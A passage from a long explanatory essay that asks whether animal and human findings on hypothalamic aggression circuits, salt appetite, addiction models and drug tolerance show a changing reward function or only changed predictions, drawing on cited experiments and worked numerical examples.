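In the same project, silencing the VMHvl made mice poke less for an opponent but not for water, and weak stimulation made them poke sooner for the next fight. Yet eight mice neither sought out nor avoided a compartment in which light activated these cells. If activating the cells were itself rewarding, the mice should have come to prefer that compartment.

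A plausible explanation is that activity in the VMHvl makes a fight more rewarding without itself being rewarding, much as hunger makes food more rewarding without being pleasant. In the notation of the first section, this activity would influence c(fight), the reward for a successful attack, rather than being the reward r. A lasting change in the VMHvl could then alter the reward function, or it could just make the animal quicker to attack without altering that function. Most experiments do not separate these two possibilities.

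### What repeated fighting changes

The best evidence that the hypothalamus itself changes comes from *Experience-dependent plasticity in an innate social behavior is mediated by hypothalamic LTP* (Stagkourakis, Spigolon and colleagues, 2020). LTP, or long-term potentiation, is a lasting increase in the strength of a connection between neurons, which neuroscientists have mostly studied as a basis for memory in the hippocampus. The researchers put a smaller male into the cage of each of 138 male mice on five consecutive days. About 77 per cent of the resident mice became aggressive. Their attacks started sooner and lasted longer as the days went on. Their aggression levelled off by the fourth or fifth day and was still above its starting level three months later.

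In brain slices, a connection from the rear of the amygdala to the VMHvl was stronger in the aggressive mice than in mice that had never fought. The aggressive mice's VMHvl cells also had more spines, the small projections on which neurons receive signals. In four living mice, the same connection grew stronger straight after a fight.

So far this is only a correlation, since fighting might strengthen the connection without the connection affecting later fights. To test for a causal link, the researchers used light to strengthen the connection in mice that had not yet met an opponent. After three days, these mice attacked more in their first encounter than control mice did. In a separate test with eight mice in each group, the researchers applied light after each daily encounter to strengthen the connection in one group and weaken it in another. By the third day, the mice with the strengthened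 connection spent about 20 per cent of each encounter attacking, against 11 per cent for the controls, though by the fifth day the controls were attacking nearly as much. The mice with the weakened connection were hardly more aggressive on the fifth day than on the first.

This seems to be the kind of setting Byrnes calls a tally of victories. But LTP strengthens connections whose two ends are active together, so in principle it could store something much more specific. If different fibres from the amygdala carried information about different opponents, strengthening only some of them would teach the mouse whom to attack.

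On the sixth day, the researchers put each mouse in an unfamiliar arena with a larger male of another strain. Mice with the artificially strengthened connection attacked for about 13 per cent of the time. Ordinary trained mice attacked for only 3 per cent, much like the mice whose connection had been weakened. The light evidently increased aggression in general, but it activated the fibres indiscriminately, and natural fighting may not. The ordinary mice may have attacked so little because they had learned to attack small males at home, or because five days of winning had not made them bold enough to attack a bigger one. Testing them against large and small strangers, in familiar and unfamiliar places, would help to separate these explanations.

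Hormones partly determine whether the connection can change. The mice that stayed peaceful had slightly less testosterone before training, and the difference grew as the aggressive mice's levels rose. When the researchers gave six peaceful mice extra testosterone, all six became aggressive, and fights now strengthened the connection. The dose raised their testosterone to more than twice the aggressive mice's average, so the experiment does not show that the much smaller natural difference is enough to have this effect. Still, hormonal control over whether a particular change can happen is what one would expect of a preset rule.

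Even here, the hypothalamus is probably not the only site of change. In a supplement to the paper, Stagkourakis and colleagues suggest that both sides of the connection change, which would include the endings of the amygdala's fibres. Caltech, where the team worked, expects training to affect several parts of the brain. An experiment on housing, described by Hashikawa and colleagues, supports this caution. A drug that activates VMHvl cells made solitary males attack anywhere, but made group-housed males attack only in their home territory. When researchers blocked the group-housed males' sense of smell, the drug made them attack in unfamiliar places too. Social life had apparently left the attack circuit usable, and smells from unfamiliar places were suppressing it.

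The fighting experiments also did not measure reward directly. A mouse might attack more because winning had become more rewarding, because it had learned to expect an easy win, or because its threshold for attack had fallen. In older experiments on rats, which Hashikawa and colleagues also review, electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus provoked attacks, and after repeated attacks, less current could provoke another. Stimulation without an attack did not have this effect. These results fit a lower threshold at least as well as a larger reward. A more informative experiment would strengthen the connection in mice that have never fought, then measure how hard they will work for access to their first opponent.

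### Fertility, hunger and salt

Liu (2024) recorded the VMHvl of the same female mice in different hormonal states and found that its activity patterns differed depending on whether the mouse was sexually receptive. Gene activity also changed in a group of cells that respond during mating. Hormones seem to switch the circuit between a few states that recur in every reproductive cycle, so this is a fairly clear preset adjustment, although it alters cells and not just the signals that reach them.

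Hunger has comparable effects on circuits for feeding. AgRP neurons, near the base of the hypothalamus, make animals seek and eat food, and they stay more active for as long as the animal goes without food. *Sequential Activation of Lateral Hypothalamic Neuronal Populations during Feeding* (Altafi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which fasting weakened a fast electrical rhythm in the ventromedial hypothalamus. Neither change requires plasticity, since a circuit with fixed connections can respond differently to different signals from the blood.

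But the connections change as well. In *Rapid Rewiring of Arcuate Nucleus Feeding Circuits by Leptin*, Pinto, Roseberry and colleagues (2004) studied mice that cannot make leptin, a hormone that fat releases. Their appetite-controlling neurons had abnormal numbers of excitatory and inhibitory connections. When the mice received leptin, the numbers began to return to normal within six hours, before the mice ate any less. This rewiring is physical but largely preset, because one hormone pushes the circuit in a predictable direction. A brain could rebuild these connections with every gain or loss of fat and still compute reward from food and bodily state in the same way.

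Changes in gene activity are harder still to interpret. Shemery, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *RNA-sequencing Reveals Altered Gene Expression in the Ventromedial Hypothalamus*, gave rats a piece of towel that had served as ferret bedding. After 20 minutes, 245 genes in the ventromedial hypothalamus, including some related to synaptic plasticity, were more or less active than in rats given a clean towel. With three rats in each group, this result identifies genes worth studying, but it does not show that any connections between neurons changed, let alone the rats' rewards.

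Salt appetite is harder to reconcile with a fixed reward function, because the effect of a sodium shortage on appetite outlasts the shortage. Rats that have been short of sodium before drink more salt solution the next time they run short, and repeated shortages can raise their intake even when they have plenty. Two rats with the same blood sodium today may want different amounts of salt because one of them ran short weeks ago.

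Byrnes classes this as a preset adjustment, and the result supports him, since the rats want more of something that every rat can want. But the rats could instead have learned that salt brings relief, which would have changed only a prediction. Researchers could test that explanation by depriving rats of sodium and not letting them taste salt until the next shortage, so that they had no experience of salt bringing relief.

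The location of the change fits Byrnes's account less well. Roitman, Na and colleagues (2002), in *Induction of a salt appetite alters dendritic morphology in nucleus accumbens and sensitizes rats to amphetamine*, found that neurons in part of the accumbens had more branches and spines in rats that had been through sodium shortages. Byrnes places the accumbens in the Learning Subsystem. These rats also reacted more strongly to amphetamine, a stimulant that raises dopamine levels, so past shortages may alter more than the reward for salt. The extra branches could be a consequence of wanting salt more, not the cause, but given this evidence, we can't safely assume that a lasting change in an inborn appetite must be in the hypothalamus.

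### Assembly, updating and tuning

*Three systems of circuit formation* (Barabási, Ferreira Castro and Engert, 2025) offers a way to classify such changes that does not depend on Byrnes's theory. In assembly, genetic programs build circuits without instruction from experience that already give the animal enough skill to cope with the world. In updating, a rare event that matters for survival rapidly alters a circuit, sometimes after a single experience. In tuning, continual small changes keep circuits stable and refine skills.

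The VMHvl's ability to produce an attack looks like an example of assembly. Half an hour with a female has an effect about as quickly as updating does, and leptin's effect on appetite circuits resembles tuning. The effect of five days of fights falls somewhere between updating and tuning, since each fight adds a little but the effect lasts for months.

Barabási and colleagues agree with Byrnes that genes can build working circuits before an animal has learned anything, and that a circuit can be plastic without plasticity having created its basic function. They disagree about how much of the brain this applies to. Byrnes thinks it applies mainly to the hypothalamus and brainstem and that the cortex starts out useless, whereas Barabási and colleagues doubt that circuits in general are built mainly through learning. Haimson and Mizrahi, in *Integrating innate and learned behavior through brain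 circuits*, also question treating innate and learned behaviour as separate subjects, but this doesn't settle which parts of an inborn circuit learning can change.

Byrnes classifies changes by how many outcomes are possible, while Barabási and colleagues classify them by what builds or alters the circuit and when. An update can therefore be preset or open-ended. Sexual experience seems to lead every normal male mouse to the same division between the sexes, but learning to fear one particular individual could have as many outcomes as there are individuals to fear.

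A talk abstract on World Wide, a website that lists scientific seminars, reports that a single defeat can make a mouse spend days avoiding the one that beat it, although mice are normally drawn to unfamiliar adults. The talk's title links this learning to oxytocin, a hormone and chemical messenger, and its receptors in the hypothalamus. Of these findings, this comes closest to open-ended learning in an inborn circuit. If the hypothalamus stores which mouse to avoid, Byrnes has drawn his boundary in the wrong place. But the amygdala might instead recognise the individual and pass that information on, with the hypothalamus supplying only the fear.

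The fighting experiments alone rule out a strictly hard-wired hypothalamus, since altering one connection there changed how much the mice learned from a fight. But no experiment has yet shown the hypothalamus coming to treat an arbitrary stimulus as rewarding or punishing in itself. Even the defeated mice may have learned only that a certain opponent predicts pain.

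## Does addiction change the source of reward or what is learned from it?

Addictive drugs raise dopamine without going through the senses. Juice has to touch the tongue and activate circuits that recognise sweetness before dopamine neurons respond to it. Nicotine excites those neurons directly, morphine silences inhibitory cells that restrain them, and cocaine slows the removal of dopamine they have released (van Huijstee and Mansvelder, 2015, *Glutamatergic synaptic plasticity in the mesocorticolimbic system in addiction*). A drug could therefore distort the learning signal, δ, while leaving the circuits that compute reward unchanged. If that is all a drug does, addiction is a poor example of a changing reward function, though people often cite it as one.

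### A surge that prediction cannot cancel

In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, turned this idea into a model. It is ordinary temporal difference learning with one addition, a surge of dopamine, D, that the drug causes each time the animal takes it. In the notation of the first section,

δ = max(r + γV(next) − V(now) + D, D)

where max means the larger of the two quantities. However well the animal predicts the drug, the error never falls below D. An ordinary reward causes no surge, and the usual formula applies.

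Suppose that a drug and a squirt of juice each yield a reward of 10, that the drug also causes a surge of 2, and that nothing rewarding follows either. With a learning rate of 0.5, the two predictions develop like this:

| Dose or squirt | Value of juice beforehand | Value of drug beforehand | Prediction error for drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 8.75 | 10.5 | 2 |
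| 5 | 9.4 | 11.5 | 2 |
| 100 | 10 | 106.5 | 2 |

From the fourth dose on, the error stays at 2 and every dose adds 1 to the drug's learned value. The reward function returns 10 throughout. By the hundredth dose, the learned value is more than ten times the reward it should predict, and it keeps rising as long as the animal takes the drug.

The drug corrupts learning only because Redish assumes that no prediction can cancel D, which puts a floor under the error and makes the drug's value keep growing. Without that floor, the error would be r + D − V, the drug's value would settle at 12, and the surge would be indistinguishable from a slightly larger reward.

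The model reproduces several features of addiction. Redish's simulated agent still chooses a large enough alternative over the drug, but the more often it has taken the drug, the larger the alternative has to be. He suggests this is why paying people to stay off cocaine helps but does not always work, and he expects it to work best early on. As the cost of each choice rises, the agent cuts back on drugs only about half as steeply as on natural rewards. Some economists had argued that addicts maximise their satisfaction over time but give little weight to the distant benefits of quitting. Redish's agent is irrational in a stronger sense, because it ends up choosing a smaller reward over larger ones. A person who foresaw this might avoid it by never starting.

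Dopamine recordings offer some support. With training, the dopamine response to a natural reward shifts to its cue, but Redish predicted that a drug would keep producing dopamine both at the cue and when the drug arrives. He cites an experiment in which rats trained with cocaine showed large dopamine rises at both times.

Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that values grow without limit in a real brain. In one variant of his model, each dose makes dopamine 1 per cent less effective, so the drug's value in the example above would level off at about 107. This also shrinks the effect of every other reward, which amounts to a fall in g, the size of reward. The more realistic version therefore includes a change in reward, which the original model doesn't need to produce addiction.

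Rats also value cocaine less than one might expect from the model. They will press a lever many times for a dose, yet *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* reports that it ranks low when they can choose something else. They seem to press so much partly because cocaine is a stimulant. In one experiment, rats had to wait ten minutes after each reward so that the stimulant effect could wear off. They then worked much less for cocaine, but no less for water sweetened with saccharin. Redish's model fits these results if the surge is small, but addiction would then develop slowly.

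### Blocking with drugs and with light

A more direct test is blocking, in which an animal fails to learn about a second cue because a first cue already predicts the outcome. Redish predicted that rats would not show blocking with cocaine, because every dose would cause a surge of dopamine and teach them about the second cue too.

In 2007, Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in rats that gave themselves cocaine, and found blocking. But in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders*, Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) argue that cocaine was a poor choice of drug. Redish's surge should come from brief bursts of firing in dopamine neurons, but cocaine leaves so much dopamine around these neurons that they fire less. Nicotine increases the bursts, so Jaffe and colleagues repeated the test with nicotine.

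The researchers gave 134 rats either food pellets or infusions of nicotine into a vein. For ten days, some of the rats in each group got the reward together with a cue, while the others got the same cue and reward at separate times. For four more days, all the rats got the reward with a second cue. The rats then had two levers, one that turned on the second cue and one that did nothing. Among the food rats, those that had received the first cue and food separately made 69 per cent of their presses on the cue lever, compared with 59 per cent for those that had received them together. This difference is the usual blocking effect. Among the nicotine rats, the figures were 55 and 57 per cent, so there was no sign of blocking.

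But neither nicotine figure was reliably above 50 per cent, the score expected of a rat that had learned nothing about the second cue. The first cue cannot block learning that would not have happened without it. Jaffe and colleagues therefore looked at the seven rats that had worked hardest for the first nicotine cue. These rats made 74 per cent of their presses on the lever for the second cue, as Redish's model predicts. Seven rats is a very small sample, and the same lever was active in both tests, so a rat that preferred one side would have scored highly in both.

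Experiments that switch on dopamine neurons with light give clearer results. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues had already shown that such stimulation can overcome blocking. The rats might have learned because the light created a prediction error that the food did not, or because they experienced the stimulation as extra reward, since an unexpectedly large reward also produces learning. Usypchuk, Maes and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding Value or Prediction Error*, separated these explanations by stimulating the neurons in both stages of training. If the stimulation is a reward, the rats should come to expect it in the first stage and so learn nothing about the added cue in the second. If it acts as a prediction error, they should still learn about the added cue.

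The experiment used 36 rats in four groups. Rats that received stimulation with their food in both stages learned about the added cue as well as they learned about a control cue. The other groups showed normal blocking, including rats that received the stimulation between trials and rats whose neurons did not respond to light. The stimulation did not seem to make the food itself more valuable, since rats did not respond more to a control cue whose food had come with stimulation.

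This is good evidence that a burst of dopamine can keep an animal learning about something it already expects, as D does in Redish's model. It is weaker evidence about drugs, because light that forces dopamine neurons to fire overrides the inhibitory cells that normally subtract the expected reward, while a drug may override them only partly. Usypchuk and colleagues also accept that the same stimulation may act as a reward when animals can press a lever to get it.

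The cocaine result may require only a change to the model. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) adds a reward threshold that rises with long drug use, and this version does predict blocking. For now, cocaine seems to behave more like a reward that rats learn to expect than like a surge that their predictions cannot cancel. The question remains open for nicotine.

### Stronger connections onto dopamine neurons

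Real drugs change the dopamine neurons as well as learned values, whereas in Redish's model they change only the values. In 2001 Mark Ungless and colleagues injected rodents once with cocaine and examined slices of their midbrains a day later. Excitatory connections onto dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area had become stronger, but those onto neighbouring inhibitory neurons had not. The effect was still present after five days but gone after ten. Van Huijstee and Mansvelder report that every addictive drug tested, including morphine, nicotine and alcohol, also strengthens these connections, but the antidepressant fluoxetine does not.

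How long the change lasts depends on how the animal gets the drug. The change produced by seven daily injections of cocaine was also gone after ten days. But Rodriguez Parkitna and Engblom (2012), in *Addictive drugs and plasticity of glutamatergic synapses on dopaminergic neurons*, report that when Billy Chen and colleagues let rats earn cocaine for themselves, the connections stayed stronger for at least three months after the rats last took it. Neither passive infusions of cocaine nor working for a natural reward had such a lasting effect. The lasting change must therefore depend partly on the animal's own learning or behaviour, not only on the chemistry of cocaine. Madsen, Brown and Lawrence (2012), in *Neuroplasticity in addiction*, suggest that taking the drug voluntarily may weaken the process that normally returns the connections to their earlier strength.

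Stress and cues that predict reward also strengthen excitatory connections onto dopamine neurons. Since stress is not rewarding, the change can't simply be a record of how rewarding something was. The change may not always occur in the same cells, though. Cocaine strengthens connections onto dopamine neurons that send fibres to the accumbens, while unpleasant events affect those that send fibres to the prefrontal cortex.

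A stronger connection onto a dopamine neuron could have the same effect as a larger reward. Suppose the inputs carrying reward become 1.5 times as strong. A fully predicted reward of 10 then has the effect of 15, which produces an error of 5, and the animal keeps learning until its prediction reaches 15. An experimenter who observed only the animal's choices would conclude that g had risen from 1 to 1.5. Under the definition from the first section, the stronger connection would count as a change in the reward function, because it alters the signal from which the animal learns. But it would only make existing rewards larger, without making anything new rewarding.

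Madsen and colleagues describe an experiment in which cocaine strengthened inputs from the pedunculopontine nucleus, a part of the brainstem that is a plausible source of reward. THC, the main active ingredient of cannabis, also strengthened them. This is perhaps the best evidence that a drug can change the size of reward, but it is indirect. Some cells in that nucleus respond to the reward an animal expects, and nobody knows whether cocaine strengthens the connections of those cells or of others.

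Cocaine also changes how these connections strengthen. Normally, a connection grows stronger when a signal arrives while the receiving neuron is active. Van Huijstee and Mansvelder explain that after cocaine, it grows stronger when the signal arrives while the neuron is inhibited. This change is to the learning rule inside the dopamine system, not to a reward or prediction the animal has already learned.

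### Mice without this plasticity

To find out what the stronger connections do, researchers deleted genes for the receptors that the strengthening requires, but only in dopamine neurons. Rodriguez Parkitna and Engblom review this work, including an experiment led by Engblom in which cocaine no longer strengthened the connections. The mice still came to prefer a compartment where they had received cocaine. Psychologists call this a *conditioned place preference* and use it to measure what an animal has learned about a drug. The mice also became more active with repeated doses, as normal mice do. This plasticity is evidently not necessary for an animal to learn to value a place where it gets cocaine, presumably because the animal stores that value elsewhere, such as in the striatum.

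Another laboratory found that similar mice formed no preference. Its mice had also lost one copy of the gene for the dopamine transporter, the protein cocaine acts on. The researchers also tested the mice without the drug after every training session, so each new session may have resembled a relapse after a break. Rodriguez Parkitna and Engblom think either difference could explain the result. A third study, using a different strain, found a normal preference.

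The effect on relapse seems clearer. If mice repeatedly visit the compartment without receiving cocaine, they lose their preference for it, but a single dose usually brings the preference back. In Engblom's experiment, the preference did not return in mice whose dopamine neurons lacked NMDA receptors, which normally trigger the strengthening. In a later experiment, mice lacking these receptors took as much cocaine as other mice, but after a period without the drug, cues for it were less likely to make them seek it again.

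If the stronger connections had made cocaine much more rewarding, mice without them should have taken less of it or formed a weaker preference for the compartment where they received it. The plasticity seems to matter more for whether old learning can return. The preference fades when the compartment no longer comes with cocaine, so it looks like a prediction and is not good evidence that the compartment has become an acquired reward. Even the link with relapse is uncertain. Without NMDA receptors, dopamine neurons fire fewer bursts, and the mice also lack a form of plasticity at inhibitory connections. Either could have prevented the relapse.

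### Which inputs change

Bartas, Derdeyn and colleagues (2026), in *Drug-induced changes in connectivity to midbrain dopamine cells*, tried to find out where the altered signals come from. They infected dopamine neurons in mice with a modified rabies virus, which travels backwards across one connection and labels the cells that send signals to the infected neuron. Twenty-four of the mice had received a single dose of cocaine, amphetamine, methamphetamine, morphine or nicotine, and nine others had received salt solution or fluoxetine.

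In the drug-treated mice, a smaller share of the labelled cells lay in the dorsal striatum, and a larger share in part of the globus pallidus, a neighbouring structure. When the researchers analysed all the regions together, they also found relatively more labelled cells in the lateral hypothalamus and in regions involved in stress, and relatively fewer in parts of the accumbens. All five addictive drugs had similar effects.

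It would be premature to conclude that drugs make dopamine neurons respond less to predictions and more to reward, even though the striatum stores much of an animal's learned value and the lateral hypothalamus may be a source of reward. The researchers measured each region's share of all labelled cells, so an increase in one region lowers the others' shares. The number of labelled cells also seems to depend on how excitable they are. When Bartas and colleagues reduced a calcium channel in part of the accumbens, the virus labelled fewer cells there. The drugs may therefore have changed the activity of these cells without changing their connections. Two rounds of anaesthesia with ketamine and xylazine also produced a pattern that resembled morphine's, so the choice of anaesthetic can distort such experiments. The tracing experiments did not test whether the mice found anything more rewarding.

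### Wanting more without liking more

Some people crave a drug they say they no longer enjoy. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed an explanation in 1993 and concluded in a 2025 review that it was still valid. They distinguish "liking", the pleasure of consuming something, from "wanting", the pull of a reward or its cues. Repeated drug use can cause *sensitization*, a stronger response to the same dose or cue. According to their theory of *incentive sensitization*, this happens in the dopamine system and increases wanting but not liking.

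Their case for separating liking from wanting began with rats whose dopamine they had almost entirely destroyed. These rats would not eat, but they made the same pleased faces as other rats when sugar water ran into their mouths, so pleasure seems not to require much dopamine. *Ventral pallidal regulation of motivated behaviors and reinforcement* (Soares-Cunha and Heinsbroek, 2023) identifies the ventral pallidum, a structure below the striatum, as important for hedonic processing. But the same structure also helps regulate dopamine neurons and carries prediction errors, so the brain does not divide neatly into one part for liking and another for wanting.

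*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* treats the pull of a cue as a combination of what the animal has learned and the state of its brain when it meets the cue. In its simplest form,

W = κ × V

where W is wanting, V is the learned value, and κ depends on the state of the brain. If κ rises from 1 to 3, a cue with a value of 10 has a pull of 30 the next time the animal sees it. Nothing about the reward or the prediction has to change. In the earlier example of Redish's model, the drug would need about 24 doses to reach a value of 30, because its value can rise only through learning. κ also differs from g, which multiplies the reward an animal learns from, whereas κ multiplies a prediction when the animal acts on it.

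The podcast Hear This Idea (2020) quotes Berridge as accepting that dopamine neurons follow the temporal difference model of prediction errors very well when new learning alone determines the value of a reward. He objects that value can also change without new learning, as it did when salt-starved rats suddenly approached a lever they had only ever associated with disgust.

*Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation* describes a test of whether cocaine can have this effect. Rats learned that one cue came with food, and separately that pressing a lever earned food. Some of them then received cocaine for several days, followed by a period without it. When the food cue was presented again, it made the 11 cocaine-treated rats press more but had no clear effect on the 13 untreated rats. The rats had learned the cue before receiving any cocaine, so the drug could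 not have raised the cue's value by adding a surge during training. The effect was only just statistically significant, and the researchers had deliberately chosen conditions in which normal rats hardly respond to the cue. Even so, the result fits a rise in κ much better than it fits Redish's model.

Three possible effects of a drug predict different results in this test and in the blocking test:

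| Effect of the drug | Learning about a second cue added to a familiar drug cue | Response to an old food cue after drug use |
|---|---|---|
| The drug itself yields more reward | Little, once the animal expects the larger reward | Unchanged |
| Each dose adds a surge that prediction cannot cancel | Continues with every dose | Unchanged |
| The brain's response to cues in general becomes stronger | Little | Stronger |

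The findings on cocaine match the last row. Panlilio's rats showed blocking, and the food cue had more influence on rats that had received cocaine. But these two results come from different experiments, and a drug might have more than one of these effects. It would be better to run both tests on the same animals, using several drugs.

If incentive sensitization is right, cues for drugs should attract animals, but not all of them do. Kearns and Weiss (2004), in *Sign-tracking (autoshaping) in rats*, found that rats readily approached and touched a lever that signalled food, but not one that signalled cocaine, at any of three doses. Robinson's laboratory later reported that rats did approach a cue for cocaine, so the result may depend on how the rats learn the cue. Still, a stronger dopamine response may not always make a cue more attractive.

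The reward function might change even if liking stays the same. Liking is pleasure, which researchers infer from facial expressions in rats and reports in people, while reward here means whatever signal the animal learns from. If the two are the same, stable liking is good evidence of stable reward, but if they differ, a drug could make the animal learn more from an event without making the event more pleasant. In Usypchuk's experiment, dopamine neurons drove learning about food without apparently increasing the food's value, which is a reason to distinguish liking from reward.

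### Old habits and weaker responses to ordinary rewards

People addicted to cocaine may also keep acting on old learning after a reward has lost its value. *How cocaine addiction can change the brain*, from Science in the Classroom, describes an experiment in which people learned which responses earned rewards, and some of the rewards then became worthless. People with cocaine addiction responded for the worthless rewards more often than others did, though both groups responded about equally for rewards that still had value. Balleine's sated rats similarly kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted. Those with addiction also did worse on a second task, which required people to hold back from the worthless options. Difficulty in holding back may therefore explain part of the first result. If so, the problem lies in control over actions, not in any learned or inborn value.

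By 2008 Redish had also stopped attributing addiction to a single cause. *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process* (Redish, Jensen and Johnson, 2008) describes addiction as a breakdown of decision-making that can happen in several ways. This seems to fit the evidence better than the surge alone, because somebody could keep taking a drug through an inflated prediction, an excessive response to cues or a habit, none of which requires a different reward function.

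Some evidence from people suggests that the reward term itself becomes smaller, though for ordinary rewards and not for the drug. Neuroscience News' *How Cocaine Rewires Brain's Reward System* covers a study in which people with cocaine addiction had weaker prediction errors in the lower part of the striatum and in the orbitofrontal cortex. Their brains responded less to the reward they received but showed no such deficit in responding to the reward they expected. In the simple formula r − V, that suggests a smaller r and a normal V.

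This comparison does not justify the word "rewires" in the headline. People whose brains already respond weakly to ordinary rewards may be more likely to become addicted. The striatum and cortex receive signals from dopamine neurons, so the source of reward could also be working normally while its signal weakens on the way. To find out whether cocaine caused the difference, researchers would need to scan people before they first used it and again after months of use.

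## Do tolerance and hedonic adaptation change reward or only its baseline?

The weak response to ordinary rewards in some people with cocaine addiction may be an extreme case of the common tendency to get used to things. A regular heroin user can survive a dose that would kill a new user because of *tolerance*, a weaker response to the same dose or event after repeated exposure. People also get used to good and bad events in their lives. For example, a new house delights its owners for some months and then feels ordinary. This return of reported happiness towards its earlier level is called *hedonic adaptation*.

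Tolerance and hedonic adaptation often do not change all rewards together. They would leave preferences as they were only if they reduced the size of reward, g, or raised its baseline, b, for all rewards together.

### Receptors that stop responding

Morphine attaches to opioid receptors, proteins on the surface of neurons that normally respond to chemicals the brain makes. When a receptor is in constant use, enzymes alter it within minutes so that it passes on less of the signal, which pharmacologists call desensitization. If the drug remains, the cell pulls receptors in from its surface and breaks some of them down. Alcohol acts partly through receptors for GABA, the brain's main inhibitory messenger. Koob (2013), in *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder*, reports that long exposure to alcohol makes these receptors work less well, possibly because cells make less of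 one component.

A standard equation shows why the user then needs more of the drug:

E = N × d / (d + K)

where E is the effect, d the dose, N the number of working receptors, and K the dose that occupies half of them. If N is 100 and K is 10, a dose of 10 has an effect of 50. If a quarter of the receptors stop working, the same dose has an effect of only 37.5, and the user has to take 20 to get back to 50. Once half of them have gone, no dose is large enough.

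Tolerance at a receptor weakens only the rewards that depend on that receptor, so this simple preset adjustment can change how an animal ranks two rewards. Suppose a sweet food yields a reward of 10 through opioid receptors and a warm bed yields 8 by another route. If the opioid effect falls by a quarter, the food yields only 7.5 and the animal now prefers the bed.

Some tolerance is learned. In 1982 Shepard Siegel and colleagues gave rats repeated heroin injections in one room and then a very large dose. The dose killed 32 per cent of the rats that received it in the usual room, 64 per cent of those that received it in a different room, and 96 per cent of rats that had never had heroin. The two experienced groups had taken the same amount of the drug, so a loss of receptors cannot explain the difference. The rats must have learned to expect heroin in the usual room, and this prediction must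 have changed their response to the drug by leading their bodies to prepare for it, much as the rats in an earlier example warmed themselves before an expected dose of alcohol.

How often an animal works for something is also a poor guide to how rewarding it still is. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* points out that two well-established theories disagree. Reinforcement theory predicts that repeating a reward will strengthen the behaviour that produces it, while habituation theory predicts that repeating any stimulus will weaken the response to it. Both effects could occur in the same animal at the same time.

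### A feeling and its opposite

In 1974, Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed a more general theory in which any strong feeling, good or bad, sets off an opposite feeling that pulls the animal back towards neutral. They called the first the *a-process* and the second the *b-process*. The a-process begins quickly and ends soon after its cause does. The b-process, in Koob's description, starts late, builds up and fades slowly, and gets larger with repetition. At any moment, the animal feels the sum of the two.

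Solomon and Corbit applied the theory to parachuting as well as to drugs. Beginners are terrified during the jump and mildly relieved afterwards, but experienced parachutists are only tense beforehand and elated for hours. Some invented numbers show the pattern:

| Event | Feeling during it | Feeling afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First dose of a drug | 10 − 2 = 8 | −2 |
| Hundredth dose | 10 − 8 = 2 | −8 |
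| First parachute jump | −10 + 2 = −8 | 2 |
| Hundredth jump | −10 + 8 = −2 | 8 |

The high from the drug shrinks from 8 to 2 by the hundredth dose, but a user who takes that dose while still suffering from the last one goes from −8 to 2. That is a gain of 10, compared with 8 for the first dose, so the user has more reason to take the drug even though it no longer feels very good. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement because the dose removes something unpleasant.

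If one adds the two columns, the drug goes from 6 to −6 and the jump from −6 to 6. The rule that produces this reversal is simple enough for a designer to write in advance. But the brain would need a separate b-process for each kind of event, or a hundred parachute jumps would also spoil the pleasure of a meal. The more b-processes it keeps, the more closely the system resembles open-ended learning, although each can only oppose a feeling that was already there.

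### How to measure a reward threshold

Researchers measure how sensitive a rat is to reward by letting it work for electrical stimulation of its brain. The weakest current it will work for is its *reward threshold*. Koob (2015) reports in *The dark side of emotion* that all the drugs people give themselves lower this threshold.

In *Hypocretin-1 receptors regulate the reinforcing and reward-enhancing effects of cocaine*, Hollander, Pham and colleagues (2012) placed electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus of ten rats. Each trial began with a free half-second burst of stimulation. The rat then had 7.5 seconds to give a wheel a quarter turn, which brought an identical burst. After every five trials, the researchers changed the current by 5 microamps, lowering it until the rat stopped responding and then raising it again. They counted a current as rewarding if the rat turned the wheel on at least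 three of the five trials. The threshold was the midpoint between rewarding and unrewarding currents, averaged over four such series. It was about 115 microamps before any drug, and an injection of cocaine lowered it.

The free burst lets the rat feel the reward just before choosing, so the rat has little need to predict it. The method also distinguishes a weaker reward from a low mood. Suppose that g, the reward per microamp, is 1 and that the rat will turn the wheel only for a reward of at least 100. If g falls to 0.8, the threshold rises from 100 to 125 microamps. Subtracting 25 from the reward for each burst would have the same effect. But if the rat felt 25 worse at every moment, whether or not it turned the wheel, both options would be worse by the same amount and the threshold would stay at 100. A higher threshold therefore suggests that the stimulation itself is less rewarding. It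 could also mean that the rat finds turning the wheel harder, which is one reason researchers record how quickly it responds.

The electrode bypasses the senses and whatever circuits compute the reward for food or water. A rise in threshold therefore shows that something at or beyond the electrode has become less sensitive, but it is weak evidence about the circuits before that point.

### Six hours of cocaine a day

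Until 1998, researchers usually let rats take cocaine for three hours a day or less, and the rats took a steady amount. Serge Ahmed and George Koob then compared 12 rats that had access for one hour a day with 12 that had six. Intake stayed level in the one-hour group, but in the six-hour group it had risen significantly by the fifth session and was still rising weeks later. The six-hour rats eventually took almost twice as much as the others, whatever the size of each dose.

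In 2002 Ahmed and colleagues repeated the comparison in rats that also had electrodes, and measured their thresholds three hours after each session and again 17 to 22 hours after it. Thresholds rose from session to session in the rats with six hours of access, but not in those with one hour or in rats that got no cocaine. According to Koob, the rise came before the increase in intake and was closely correlated with it. Thresholds had not returned to their starting level when the next session began, so each day's rise added to what remained of the previous day's. In later experiments with heroin, methamphetamine and nicotine, thresholds and intake also rose together.

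This fits the opponent-process theory well. Cocaine lowers the threshold while it is acting and raises it afterwards, and with six hours of access the after-effect has no time to fade. But the order of events does not prove that the higher threshold made the rats take more. Long access could have caused both changes, with the threshold rising first.

The best test is to block the after-effect. Koob attributes part of the b-process to stress chemicals, especially corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF). Drugs that block CRF reverse the rise in threshold during withdrawal from nicotine and alcohol, and they reduce drug-taking in rats with long access. But a CRF blocker also reduced cocaine intake in rats with short access, whose thresholds should have been normal, so it may reduce the appeal of cocaine in some other way. In later trials, CRF blockers did not reduce craving in people with alcohol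 dependence.

### Moving the set point

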